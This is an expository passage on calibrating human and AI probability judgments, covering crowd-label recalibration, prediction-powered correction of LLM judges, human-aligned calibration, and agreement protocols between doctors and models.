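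Recalibrating individuals made them miss more cases, probably in part because a weak judge of a rare event should hardly ever be confident. Suppose a labeler is right about 75% of cancerous cells and 75% of healthy ones, and 20% of cells are cancerous. Of every 100 cells, she says yes to 15 cancerous and 20 healthy ones. A yes from her therefore means a 43% chance of cancer (15/35), and her recalibrated labels never go above 50%. If nine such labelers all say yes, their average is still 43%, although nine independent yeses would make cancer almost certain. The second recalibration corrects this. In one of the DiagnosUs datasets, about three quarters of the images with crowd labels between 29% and 43% were cancerous, and the second recalibration moved many of those images above 50%.

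Data on each individual were also scarce. Somebody who judged 200 images, the minimum for the contest, had seen about 67 with feedback, only about 13 of them cancerous. The crowd's map could use everybody's answers.

The researchers measured calibration using expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across ten bins. Under both feedback conditions, the error was lowest for labels with both recalibrations and highest for labels with only the individual one. Recalibrating each expert and then averaging can therefore produce worse calibration than not recalibrating at all.

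Next, they trained neural networks on each set of labels and tested them on images left out of training. The networks largely reproduced the pattern in their labels. With 20% feedback, the ones trained on fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest cancerous cells. Networks trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24%, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels, so they did not learn some of the labelers' bias. But every network was worse calibrated than its labels, so a developer who starts with well-calibrated labels still has to check the model's calibration.

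A companion study, *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, also found that networks trained on recalibrated probabilities were more accurate and closer to expert judgments. But it reports a trade-off between a network's calibration and how well its uncertainty matches people's.

### Why more labelers can make things worse

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect more of them and take a majority vote. This works only if most labelers are right. If each misses a cancerous cell with probability $q$, independently of the others, a majority of three misses it with probability

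$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

Suppose labelers err independently, each with probability $q$, and the majority vote decides the label. Adding labelers then makes the label more reliable only if $q$ is below 50%. When $q$ is 35%, the majority is wrong 28% of the time with three labelers and 17% with nine. When $q$ is 60%, the error rate rises from 65% with three labelers to 73% with nine.

Epping and colleagues found such a case in older data from university students. In blocks where 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and the miss rate rose as the crowd grew from one to seven. On DiagnosUs, most people caught most of the cancerous cells, so voting helped, but less than the formula predicts. If their errors were independent, nine voters who each missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells would together miss 17% to 27%. The crowd missed 28%, probably because some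 cells are hard for everybody.

Recalibrating the crowd's average removed the problem in this experiment. With both recalibrations, adding labelers steadily reduced misses, even though the recalibrated labelers individually missed more than half.

Asking for probabilities also helps, because a vote discards how sure people are. Suppose three labelers put the chance that a skin lesion is a harmless mole at 55%, 60% and 5%. The vote is two to one for a mole, but the average is 40%, which points to melanoma. In the 2023 study, individuals were right 66.3% of the time whichever way they answered. Crowd labels were right 82.9% of the time with yes-or-no answers and 88.2% with probabilities. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) reports similar results for everyday photographs. About six people per image who stated probabilities were as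 useful for training as 51 who each named one category, although each answer took much longer. For specialists, whose time is expensive, it is unclear whether needing fewer people makes up for the longer answers.

### Correcting thousands of machine judgments with a few hundred labels

Expert time is even scarcer when evaluating AI models. Developers may need thousands of answers marked, and they often use another language model as the judge. This judge is cheap but biased, for example toward longer answers. Prediction-powered inference uses a few expert labels to remove the bias from the judge's average mark.

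Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts mark a random 200 of them. The judge passes 160 of these and the experts pass 140, so the judge is too lenient by 20 in 200, or 10 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is $80\% - 10\% = 70\%$. In general, let $J_N$ be the judge's pass rate on all $N$ answers, and let $J_m$ and $E_m$ be the judge's and the experts' pass rates on the $m$ answers that the experts marked. The estimate is

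$$\hat\theta = J_N - (J_m - E_m)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the labeled answers are a random sample. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise.

The precision depends on how much the gap between judge and expert varies. Say that the judge wrongly passed 24 of the 200 answers and wrongly failed 4. The gap is then $+1$ for 24 answers, $-1$ for 4 and 0 for the other 172. Its mean is 0.10 and its variance is $28/200 - 0.10^2 = 0.13$. The standard error of the corrected rate is

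$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.13}{200}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 points. If the developers ignored the judge and used only the 200 expert labels, they would also estimate 70%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/200}$, or 3.2 points. To get down to 2.6 points with experts alone they would need about 315 labels, so the judge saves them roughly 115. The judge's own 80% has a standard error of only 0.4 points, which makes it look far more trustworthy than it is.

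An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, works from the judge's error rates on good and bad answers. It also gives 70% here, but by the variance formula of Chen and colleagues its standard error is 3.8 points, so the developers would do better to ignore the judge. A newer variant of prediction-powered inference beats both by giving the judge's marks a weight between 0 and 1, according to how informative they are. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of expert labels that the weighted combination is worth:

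$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - m/N)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.43, and 200 labels are worth about 345. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 expert labels for each system compared. Adjusting the judge's instructions requires a separate set of answers, because a judge tuned on the labeled sample will seem more accurate than it is.

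Many researchers instead check that a judge agrees well with people and then analyze its raw scores. Arawjo's simulations suggest this is unsafe. For ratings on a scale, the risk of finding a false difference between two systems was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random error gives very consistent scores, so even a slight preference for one system's style becomes statistically significant.

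Random sampling is also the main practical restriction, since evaluators often prefer to spend expert time where results are still unclear. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier answers determine which two models people compare next.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

All of this assumes the experts' labels are correct. Suppose instead that the experts call 10% of bad cases good and 20% of good cases bad. In a group of cases where 10% are good, they will label $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 17\%$ as good. Labeling more cases gives a more precise estimate of 17%, and averaging over more experts with the same error rates also gives 17%.

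Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, tested the effect of recalibrating models to unreliable labels. They used models for four datasets, on subjects such as income and credit default, and simulated two to four annotators with different error rates. In 11 of 12 comparisons, recalibrating to the average of the noisy labels made the models' true calibration worse. On the income data, one method raised the calibration error from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points.

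If the error rates are known, the true share of positive cases can be recovered by subtracting the false-positive rate from the observed share of positive labels, then dividing by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. In the example, $(0.17 - 0.10)/(0.80 - 0.10)$ gives 10%. This correction reduced the calibration error on the income data to 0.8 points. If the error rates are unknown, having three or more annotators label the same cases can be enough to estimate them from the pattern of agreement.

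That estimate makes two strong assumptions, that annotators err independently given the true answer and that their error rates don't depend on the model's score. If experts from the same school all misread the same hard cases, their agreement will look like accuracy. Hanada and Futami also tested photographs labeled by real people, where neither assumption is guaranteed. Ordinary recalibration cut the error from 2.8 points to 0.45 when measured against those people's labels, but it made calibration worse when measured against the reference labels. The correction still helped on these images, but a team without reference labels could not have checked that directly.

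Some cases may also have no single correct answer. *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree, the case is often ambiguous, and a model should match the spread of their answers. On that view, correcting for error rates would remove real information.

Correcting a model's average rating can leave little else to fix, as a study of workplace tasks shows. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) used a survey in which people rated AI-written work from occupations they had experience in. The scale had nine points, and 7 or more meant usable without edits. The workers found 61.1% of the responses in the test set acceptable. Across 33 setups of language-model judges, the figure ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, even though most judges ranked the responses moderately well.

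Isotonic regression on the workers' ratings brought every judge's average almost exactly into line with the workers' average, to within 0.003 points for all the judges with nearly complete data. But the best recalibrated judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Predicting ratings from its scores left a typical error of 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 when every response got the same prediction. Recalibrating the probability that a response was acceptable fixed the overall acceptance rate, but so did giving every response the same probability without using the judge. Model A was calibrated in much the same way, without using any information about individual patients.

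The low correlation may partly reflect how the data was collected. Each response had only one rating, and if two workers would have disagreed about it, no judge could have predicted both. Whatever the cause, the judges save little expert time. With $\rho^2$ at 0.085, 200 labels out of 10,000 are worth only about 218 by Arawjo's formula. When Lyu and Thompson tried prediction-powered inference on this data, it brought at most small gains. They also cite a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model under evaluation can never save more than half the labels. Experts therefore remain necessary for this kind of evaluation, at least until the judges are clearly better than the models they evaluate.

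### The role this leaves the expert

Each label an expert supplies in this way has a large effect on the estimate. In the example of the 10,000 answers, 200 expert labels lowered the estimated pass rate by 10 points. Changing one expert label moves the estimate by half a point, as much as changing the judge's marks on 50 answers. A mistaken label can shift the estimate by the same amount, which is a reason to have several experts label the same cases and to look into their disagreements.

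The expert, however, can't change any individual decision. She doesn't choose which cases to review, because the sample has to be random. The corrected rate shows that the judge is too lenient, but not on which answers. If the error rate in the sample holds for the answers no expert read, the judge wrongly passed about 1,200 of them, and the correction doesn't change those decisions.

A recalibration map assigns the same new probability to every case with the same score. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who objected that a sepsis alert ignored her patient's leukemia, could contribute a label for that patient. But fitting the map would pool her label with those of other patients with similar scores, most of whom presumably don't have leukemia, so her patient's probability would hardly change. To use what she knew, the hospital would have to add leukemia to the model's inputs or let her overrule the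 alert.

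## Fitting the model's confidence to the expert's confidence

A model could also take the expert's confidence about a case into account before showing a number. The main reason is that a perfectly calibrated model can mislead an expert who uses it sensibly.

### How a calibrated model can mislead

Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of sepsis at either 40% or 60%. Before seeing this number, the doctor is either unsure whether the patient has sepsis or fairly sure that they do. All four combinations are equally common. The table gives the share of patients in each combination who have sepsis.

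| | Doctor unsure | Doctor fairly sure | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at 40% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Model at 60% | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| All patients | 42.5% | 57.5% | 50% |

The right-hand column shows that the model is calibrated. The doctor is calibrated too, if "unsure" means 42.5% to her and "fairly sure" means 57.5%. Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the chance of sepsis is above 50%. A fairly sure doctor should treat when the model's estimate is 40% and withhold treatment when it is 60%. Few doctors would do that, since it means taking a higher probability of sepsis as a reason not to treat.

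Patients with leukemia could produce a pattern like this. Many of them look ill, which makes the doctor fairly sure they have sepsis, and have abnormal white cell counts, which raise the model's estimate. Those without sepsis lower the true rate in the group where both the doctor and the model are confident.

If a doctor only ever takes higher confidence, her own or the model's, as a reason to treat, her best rule is to treat everyone except the patients the model puts at 40% and about whom she is unsure. This rule is right for 70% of patients. The best possible rule also leaves untreated the patients the model puts at 60% and about whom she is fairly sure, and it is right for 72.5%. The contradiction therefore lowers her accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. She still does much better with the model, because she would be right for only 57.5% of patients on her own, and the model alone would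 be right for 60%.

### Alignment error

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, analyze when this problem arises. Write $h$ for the expert's confidence that the outcome is positive, $b$ for the model's, and $Y = 1$ for a positive outcome. The maximum alignment error is

$$\text{MAE} = \max_{h \le h',\; b \le b'} \big[P(Y = 1 \mid h, b) - P(Y = 1 \mid h', b')\big]$$

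When the expert's or the model's confidence rises and the other's does not fall, the outcome should be at least as common as before. The maximum alignment error is the largest drop in the outcome's true rate that violates this rule. In the example it is 0.30, because the true rate falls from 75% to 45% when the model's confidence stays at 60% and the doctor goes from unsure to fairly sure. A model with a maximum alignment error of zero is perfectly aligned with the expert, and a model that is both aligned and calibrated has human-aligned calibration.

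A decision rule is monotone if higher confidence from the model or the expert never turns a decision to act into a decision not to act. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the model is perfectly calibrated, the expert's confidence rises with the true frequency, and every monotone rule is worse than the best rule. This can occur even if the model gives the exact probability of the outcome given its input, because the expert's confidence also reflects information the model does not have.

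They also prove that good alignment limits the damage. If the alignment error is at most $\alpha$, some monotone rule falls short of the best rule by no more than

$$\alpha\left[u(1,1) - u(0,1) + \tfrac{3}{2}\big(u(0,0) - u(1,0)\big)\right]$$

where $u(t, y)$ is the value of decision $t$ when the outcome is $y$. With 1 point for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, this is $2.5\alpha$. In the example the bound is therefore 0.75, while the true loss is 0.025, so the bound is informative only for small alignment errors.

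Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalyzed 15,063 answers from 471 people on four yes-or-no tasks. People judged the period of a painting, whether an online comment was sarcastic, the city in a photograph, or whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year according to census data. They stated their confidence before and after seeing a confidence presented as a model's, which was the average confidence of earlier participants with some noise added. In all four tasks, people moved further toward a positive answer when the displayed confidence was higher, whatever their initial confidence. This suggests that people follow roughly monotone rules in practice.

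| Task | Alignment error | Model alone (c statistic) | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Art | 0.058 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Census | 0.298 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

People with the model did better than the model alone only on Cities, the best-aligned task. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez take this as support for their theory, but the other results fit it less well. People fell short of the model by only 0.001 on Census, the worst-aligned task, and by 0.047 on Art, where alignment was much better. The four tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle much, and the researchers urge caution about the conclusion until someone varies alignment within one task.

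### Recalibrating for each level of the expert's confidence

Multicalibration can repair the misalignment. Computer scientists introduced it as a fairness requirement: when a model predicts 70%, the outcome should occur 70% of the time within each of many groups of people, not only on average. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez apply it to groups defined by the expert's confidence. They prove that if a model is calibrated to within $\alpha/2$ at each level of the expert's confidence, its alignment error is essentially at most $\alpha$.

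In the sepsis example, the doctor would first record whether she is unsure or fairly sure. When she is unsure, the software would replace the model's 40% with 10% and its 60% with 75%. When she is fairly sure, it would replace 40% with 70% and 60% with 45%. She can then treat every patient whose displayed number is above 50%, a rule that is both natural and the best possible.

With real data, one method is to group past cases with known outcomes by the expert's stated confidence. Within each confidence level, the software sorts the cases by the model's probability and divides them into bins of equal size. It then replaces each probability with the share of positive outcomes in its bin. Each level needs enough cases, so the method needs more data if the expert uses many levels or rarely uses some of them.

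The expert also has to state her confidence before she sees the model's number, and understand that this number already accounts for it. Suppose a fairly sure doctor, whose own estimate is 57.5%, sees the corrected 45% and averages the two as if they were independent opinions. She gets 51% and wrongly treats the patient. If she does this with every patient, she is right for 70% of them, and the benefit of the correction is gone. She should depart from the corrected number only for a reason that her stated confidence did not reflect.

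### The card game

Two years later, in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested their theory in an experiment with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, a computer picked one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, stated their confidence that the picked card was red, and guessed its color. They then saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could revise both answers. They won a point, worth £0.12, for a correct final guess and lost one for a wrong guess.

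The AI was calibrated by design. Each of its probabilities applied to two piles, one with more red cards than the probability implied and the other with fewer by the same amount. The researchers controlled alignment by how they chose the 21 cards. For example, the AI's probability might be 46% for both a pile with 36 red cards and a pile with 24. In the misaligned group, the draw favored black cards by four to one in the redder pile and red cards by four to one in the other. The first card would then be red only 24% of the time from the pile with 36 reds, compared with 70% from the pile with 24. At the same AI probability, people would therefore be more confident of red when red was less likely.

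Another group saw cards with the opposite bias, which exaggerated the difference between the piles, and a third saw an unbiased draw. The fourth, recalibrated group saw the same kind of misleading cards as the misaligned group, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's probabilities using data from 302 other participants. Each group had about 100 people.

| Group | Bias in the cards shown | Maximum alignment error |
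|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | none | 0.06 |
| Exaggerated | away from the AI's number | 0.10 |
| Recalibrated | toward the AI's original number | 0.12 |
| Misaligned | toward the AI's number | 0.20 |

The researchers then measured how often people's final guess matched the pile's majority color. After a wrong first guess, this rate was at least 0.15 higher in the unbiased and exaggerated groups than in the misaligned group. Recalibration raised the rate by only 0.02 after a wrong first guess, and by the same amount after a correct one. The evidence for a gain was strong after a correct first guess, but after a wrong one the odds that recalibration helped at all were only about 2.6 to 1.

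It's hard to credit alignment with the whole gain of 0.15, because the groups saw different evidence. The misaligned group's cards pointed toward the AI's number, so people's first guesses differed from the AI's predictions less often, and there were fewer chances for the AI to correct them. The recalibrated and misaligned groups saw cards drawn in the same way and differed only in the AI's numbers, so the difference of 0.02 between them is a better guide to what a hospital might gain by multicalibrating a model it already has. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect with more calibration data or finer bins, which is plausible, since recalibration lowered the alignment error only to 0.12.

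The bound on monotone rules doesn't explain the gain of 0.15 either. The researchers calculated that the best monotone rule would have been almost equally accurate in every group. If alignment helped, it may have made a good rule easier to find.

### Learning when to trust the model

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, examine how this alignment affects what an expert has to learn. Suppose an expert has four levels of confidence and the model has 13. Without alignment, she has to learn the right decision for each of the 52 combinations separately, because knowing one tells her nothing about the others. With perfect alignment, she only has to learn four cutoffs, one for each level of her own confidence, and she acts whenever the model's confidence is above the cutoff for her level.

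Regret measures how hard it is to learn the best decision rule. It is the total value that a learner loses over $T$ cases compared with somebody who knew the rule from the start. With $|H|$ levels of human confidence and $|B|$ levels of model confidence, regret without alignment grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{|H|\,|B|\,T}$ in the worst case. With perfect alignment, an algorithm can keep it to the order of $\sqrt{|H|\,T \log T}$. This second bound does not depend on $|B|$, so a perfectly aligned model can report finer probabilities without making the expert's task harder.

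In replays of the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, algorithms that exploited this structure had lower regret than one that learned every combination separately. The exception was Census, where positive outcomes did not become steadily more common as the model's number rose. Alignment was imperfect in every task, so the advantage does not require perfect alignment. But the learners were algorithms, so the result doesn't show that people learn faster too. It also assumes that the learner finds out the true outcome after every decision. This holds for a doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive, but not for a bank, which never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

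### Advice that is deliberately overconfident

An earlier finding seems to count against calibration altogether. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used the same four tasks and noticed that people who saw advice adjusted their answers only about half the time. They trained neural networks to predict whether a person would adjust an answer and by how much, then searched for the stated confidence that would lead to the best final answers. The solution was to recommend the same answer with exaggerated confidence.

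Fifty people per task each received either the original advice, which was roughly calibrated, or the exaggerated version. Exaggeration raised accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat of the experiment in Britain with two of the tasks, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite this result as a puzzle that motivated their theory, but alignment can't explain it. Exaggerating the model's probabilities doesn't change their order, and the alignment error depends only on that order. A simpler explanation is that people gave too little weight to advice that was better than their own answers. In the data behind the method, people were right 64% to 73% of the time before they saw the advice, and the advice was right about 80% of the time, so anything that made them follow it more was likely to help.

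This gives little reason to exaggerate a model's confidence to an expert. A doctor with side information should sometimes resist the model, and she can judge when to do so only if its numbers mean what they appear to mean. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or long-term use, and people who notice that a stated 95% is right only 80% of the time would presumably start to discount it. The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use. (The white-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* concerns a different benefit, the effect of a model's confidence on how well people judge later without it.)

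### What calibration leaves out

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies decision-making under uncertainty, objects to calibration as the goal for a different reason. On the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, she points out that treating a calibrated prediction as correct is the best a decision-maker can do only if they know nothing else about the case, a condition theorists sometimes leave out. Organizations usually keep experts involved because they expect them to know more than the prediction, and if the experts don't, the organizations might as well automate the decision.

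Multicalibration only partly addresses this objection, because it uses the doctor's side information only to the extent that her stated confidence reflects it. She may be equally unsure about two patients, one because of leukemia and the other because two tests contradict each other. If the model gives both patients 60%, both get the same corrected number.

Hullman also objects that calibration doesn't show whether a decision about a particular person is a good one. Models A and B from the first section are both perfectly calibrated, yet B may assign 80% or 13.3% to a patient to whom A assigns 30%. A doctor who has to defend her treatment of that patient can't do so by pointing out that the model was calibrated. She may also be the one to notice that the model's assumptions no longer hold, since developers often check calibration before a model goes into use and only sporadically afterward.

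### Exchanging probabilities until they agree

A doctor could convey more of what she knows if she and the model responded to each other several times. The theory of such exchanges goes back to Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976, which concerns two people who start from the same prior probabilities, see different evidence and update by Bayes' rule. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), the two probabilities must be equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two such people can reach agreement by repeatedly telling each other their probabilities, provided the number of possible situations is finite. Aaronson showed in 2005 that approximate agreement takes a limited number of messages, however complicated the evidence is.

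Real doctors and models do not share a correct prior, and exact Bayesian updating is often computationally infeasible. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace these assumptions with a weaker one, conversation calibration. With $p_k$ for the probability that one party states in round $k$ and $p_{k-1}$ for the other party's number in the round before, it requires

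$$P(Y = 1 \mid p_k,\, p_{k-1}) = p_k$$

Of all the cases in which the model's number is 40% and the doctor answers 70%, for example, 70% must turn out to be sepsis. (The formal definition allows small errors and groups similar numbers together.)

In the sepsis example, when the model predicts 40%, a doctor with enough experience of it would answer 10% if she is unsure and 70% if she is fairly sure. When it predicts 60%, she would answer 75% or 45%. These answers are conversation-calibrated. The model has no further information to add, so it repeats her number and they agree in round three. The doctor has made the same correction that multicalibration would have made.

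Conversation-calibrated answers have a useful property. Each one lowers the average squared error by the average squared size of the revision. Here the doctor moves the number by 30 points for half the patients and by 15 points for the other half. The error therefore falls by $0.5 \times 0.3^2 + 0.5 \times 0.15^2 = 0.056$, from 0.240 to 0.184. More generally, as long as the parties still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in at least a share $\delta$ of cases, each round lowers the average error by at least $\varepsilon^2\delta$. The error is never more than 1 at the start and can't go below 0. So in all but a share $\delta$ of cases, the parties come within $\varepsilon$ of each other after at most

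$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 \delta}$$

rounds. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the doctor and the model will be within 10 percentage points of each other for 90% of patients after at most 1,000 rounds.

The limit of a thousand rounds is a worst case and doesn't predict the usual length of a conversation. Reaching it would take a model that starts with the largest possible error and improves by the smallest possible amount in every round. The model in the example starts with an error of 0.24, which lowers the limit to 240 rounds. Nobody with only the information in the table could get the error below 0.184, which lowers the limit further to 56, and the conversation in fact takes three rounds. The limit does not depend on how many inputs the model has or how complicated the evidence is, and a conversation can go on for long only if it keeps improving the predictions.

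The number of past cases required may be a bigger obstacle. Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that makes any existing model conversation-calibrated, however the person using it behaves. The number of cases their guarantee requires grows in proportion to $1/(\varepsilon^6\delta^3)$, which is a billion when both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.1. Even with that many cases, the limit on rounds is still 2,000, not 1,000. This too is a worst case, since the guarantee holds even if the cases arrive in an order designed to make prediction hard, but a billion cases is far more than any one doctor has on record.

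In another version of the protocol, the doctor and the model can each name the treatment they consider best instead of giving probabilities. They stop when, under each party's own forecast, the other's choice is nearly as good as its own. The corresponding limit is about $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds, or 100 at the same settings. But naming only actions can lose information. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two parties hold alternate links in a chain of evidence. They add one link per round if they exchange exact probabilities, but if they exchange only recommended actions, they repeat the first recommendation forever, and with three links they settle on the wrong action a quarter of the time.

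### When agreement pools what both parties know

Two parties can also agree without having learned anything from each other. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coin flips and have to predict whether the two differ. Seeing one flip leaves the probability at 50%, so they both answer 50% and agree at once. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known the answer for certain. The sepsis example went better because the doctor could learn everything the model had to contribute from its prediction of 40% or 60%.

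*Collaborative Prediction* gives a condition under which agreement does pool the information. The condition depends on a benchmark, such as all linear models that use both parties' evidence. On any set of cases where some benchmark model predicts better than the average outcome would, at least one party must also be able to do so with its own evidence alone, if only slightly. The coins don't meet this condition if the benchmark includes a model that compares them, because neither coin is any help without the other.

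The parties must also meet a stricter standard than conversation calibration. Among cases with the same last two numbers, no model available to the party who spoke last should predict better than that party did. If both parties meet this standard and the condition holds, then after enough rounds their predictions are about as accurate as the best benchmark model, although neither has seen the other's evidence. This is because if a benchmark model could still improve on the agreed predictions, one of the parties could too. The conversation therefore ends with groups of cases that are indistinguishable sets for both parties.

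Once two ideal Bayesians agree, their predictions are at least as accurate as the best linear function of everything the two have seen between them. A linear function adds up the separate effects of the findings, so this result covers anything the doctor has noticed that raises or lowers the risk by itself. But a finding that matters only because it changes the meaning of something in the model's input may get lost, as in the coin example. Leukemia could be partly such a finding, if the doctor mentions it mainly because it makes an abnormal white cell count less alarming.

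### Do people meet the condition?

The algorithm of Collina and colleagues ensures that the model is conversation-calibrated, but their theoretical paper assumes the same of the human and doesn't test this on people. Existing data can test the assumption indirectly. A conversation-calibrated answer is the correct probability given both parties' latest numbers, so decisions based on it must be right at least as often as decisions based on the model's number alone. In the data that Vodrahalli and colleagues used to build their method, the advice was right about 80% of the time, but people who had seen it were right only 74% to 77% of the time, so their final answers can't have been conversation-calibrated. Most of the bail judges would fail a similar test, since they did worse than the algorithm whose recommendations they had seen.

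The people in those tasks answered 32 questions and never found out which answers were right, so they could not learn how reliable the advice was. A specialist who works with the same model for years and sees the outcomes might do much better, but the judges' experience suggests that time alone is not enough.

Shi and colleagues tested the condition directly on language models. Two copies of a model each saw half of a small maze and exchanged messages over four rounds about the next move. For three of the four models tested, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move. The stated probabilities were poorly calibrated given the other copy's latest message. The researchers then used 100 mazes to train a small network that adjusted each stated probability based on the other copy's previous one. The correction at least doubled the share of mazes solved for every model. Part of the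 gain arose because the right move was nearly always down or right. For one of the models, a simple rule that replaced the rare moves did about as well as the network.

Software could correct a doctor's answers in the same way, but it would need to use the model's number as well as hers. Suppose she tends to move halfway toward the number she has just heard. If the model's number is 40% and her evidence points to 70%, she says 55%. If the model's number is 60% and her evidence points to 50%, she also says 55%. Recalibrating her answers alone can't separate these cases, but a correction that uses both her answer and the model's number can. Fitting that correction would require outcomes for many of her past conversations.

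*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) instead controls the AI's side of the exchange. Users set rules for the collaboration, and an algorithm enforces them over a series of conversations by adjusting the sets of possible answers the AI presents.

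## Training the expert's own confidence

Software can correct a doctor's stated probabilities without her learning anything. If she learns to state better probabilities herself, she can also use them when the software isn't running and when she must decide whether to overrule it. How much she can learn depends on what she finds out after each judgment.

### Outcomes, summaries and the model's number

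Suppose a doctor estimates a 90% chance of sepsis for each patient in a group, but only 70% of them have it. With outcome feedback, she learns whether each patient had sepsis, one at a time. No single result shows that 90% was too high, because a calibrated doctor would also be wrong about one such patient in ten. Three misses among her first ten patients would not be conclusive either, since a calibrated doctor would have three or more about 7% of the time. After 30 misses in 100 patients, there would be little doubt that her estimates were too high, provided she had kept track of them.

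With summary feedback, someone else keeps the expert's record and tells her that of the 100 patients she put at 90%, 70 had sepsis. This tells her how far to lower her 90% estimates, but not which patients should have had lower ones. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, trainers often need 100 or more judgments to estimate how miscalibrated one person is.

A third kind of feedback is to show a doctor the model's probability for a case after she has stated her own. She can get this feedback immediately for every case, even if nobody ever learns the outcome. Since the probability varies from case to case, she could in principle learn from it which cases are hard. But it only indicates how much confidence the model's prediction deserves. A doctor who is less accurate than the model should usually be less confident, and one who has information the model lacks may have good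 reason to be more confident.

Outcome feedback has a poor record in experiments, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites two studies in which such feedback failed to improve calibration. Yet weather forecasters and experienced bridge players, who soon find out how each judgment turned out, are very well calibrated. This may be because they have usually made far more judgments than people can make during an experiment.

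*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) also raises a theoretical doubt about calibration training in general. A person whose probabilities are coherent, and who knows all earlier outcomes before making each new judgment, always expects to be calibrated. If a doctor had noticed that only 70% of the patients she gave a 90% chance of being ill were ill, she would already have changed the number. Without outcomes, she can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar cases only if she regards them as independent. A doctor who doesn't know how common sepsis is this winter can't regard her patients that way, because if her guess is too high, it is too high for all of them. She needs to know this winter's rate, and general training in caution would be a poor substitute. Kadane and Lichtenstein suspect that efforts to train calibration may be misplaced, although they don't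 think their argument explains away the overconfidence that experiments keep finding.

### Training with a record of past judgments

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) provides the classic evidence for summary feedback. People answered general-knowledge questions, stated how likely they were to be right, and received detailed feedback on their probabilities after each session of 200 questions. They improved a good deal over the 11 sessions of the first experiment, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to need no training on some of the tasks.

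The people in the longer program never learned the correct answer to any question, so they must have improved by using the summaries alone. In a follow-up, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 questions to 15 of their former trainees, three months to a year after training. They compared the trainees with 12 untrained people and with eight researchers in the field, including themselves, who knew from their own work that people tend to be overconfident.

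| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Rise in confidence when accuracy rises by 10 points | 3.7 points | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |

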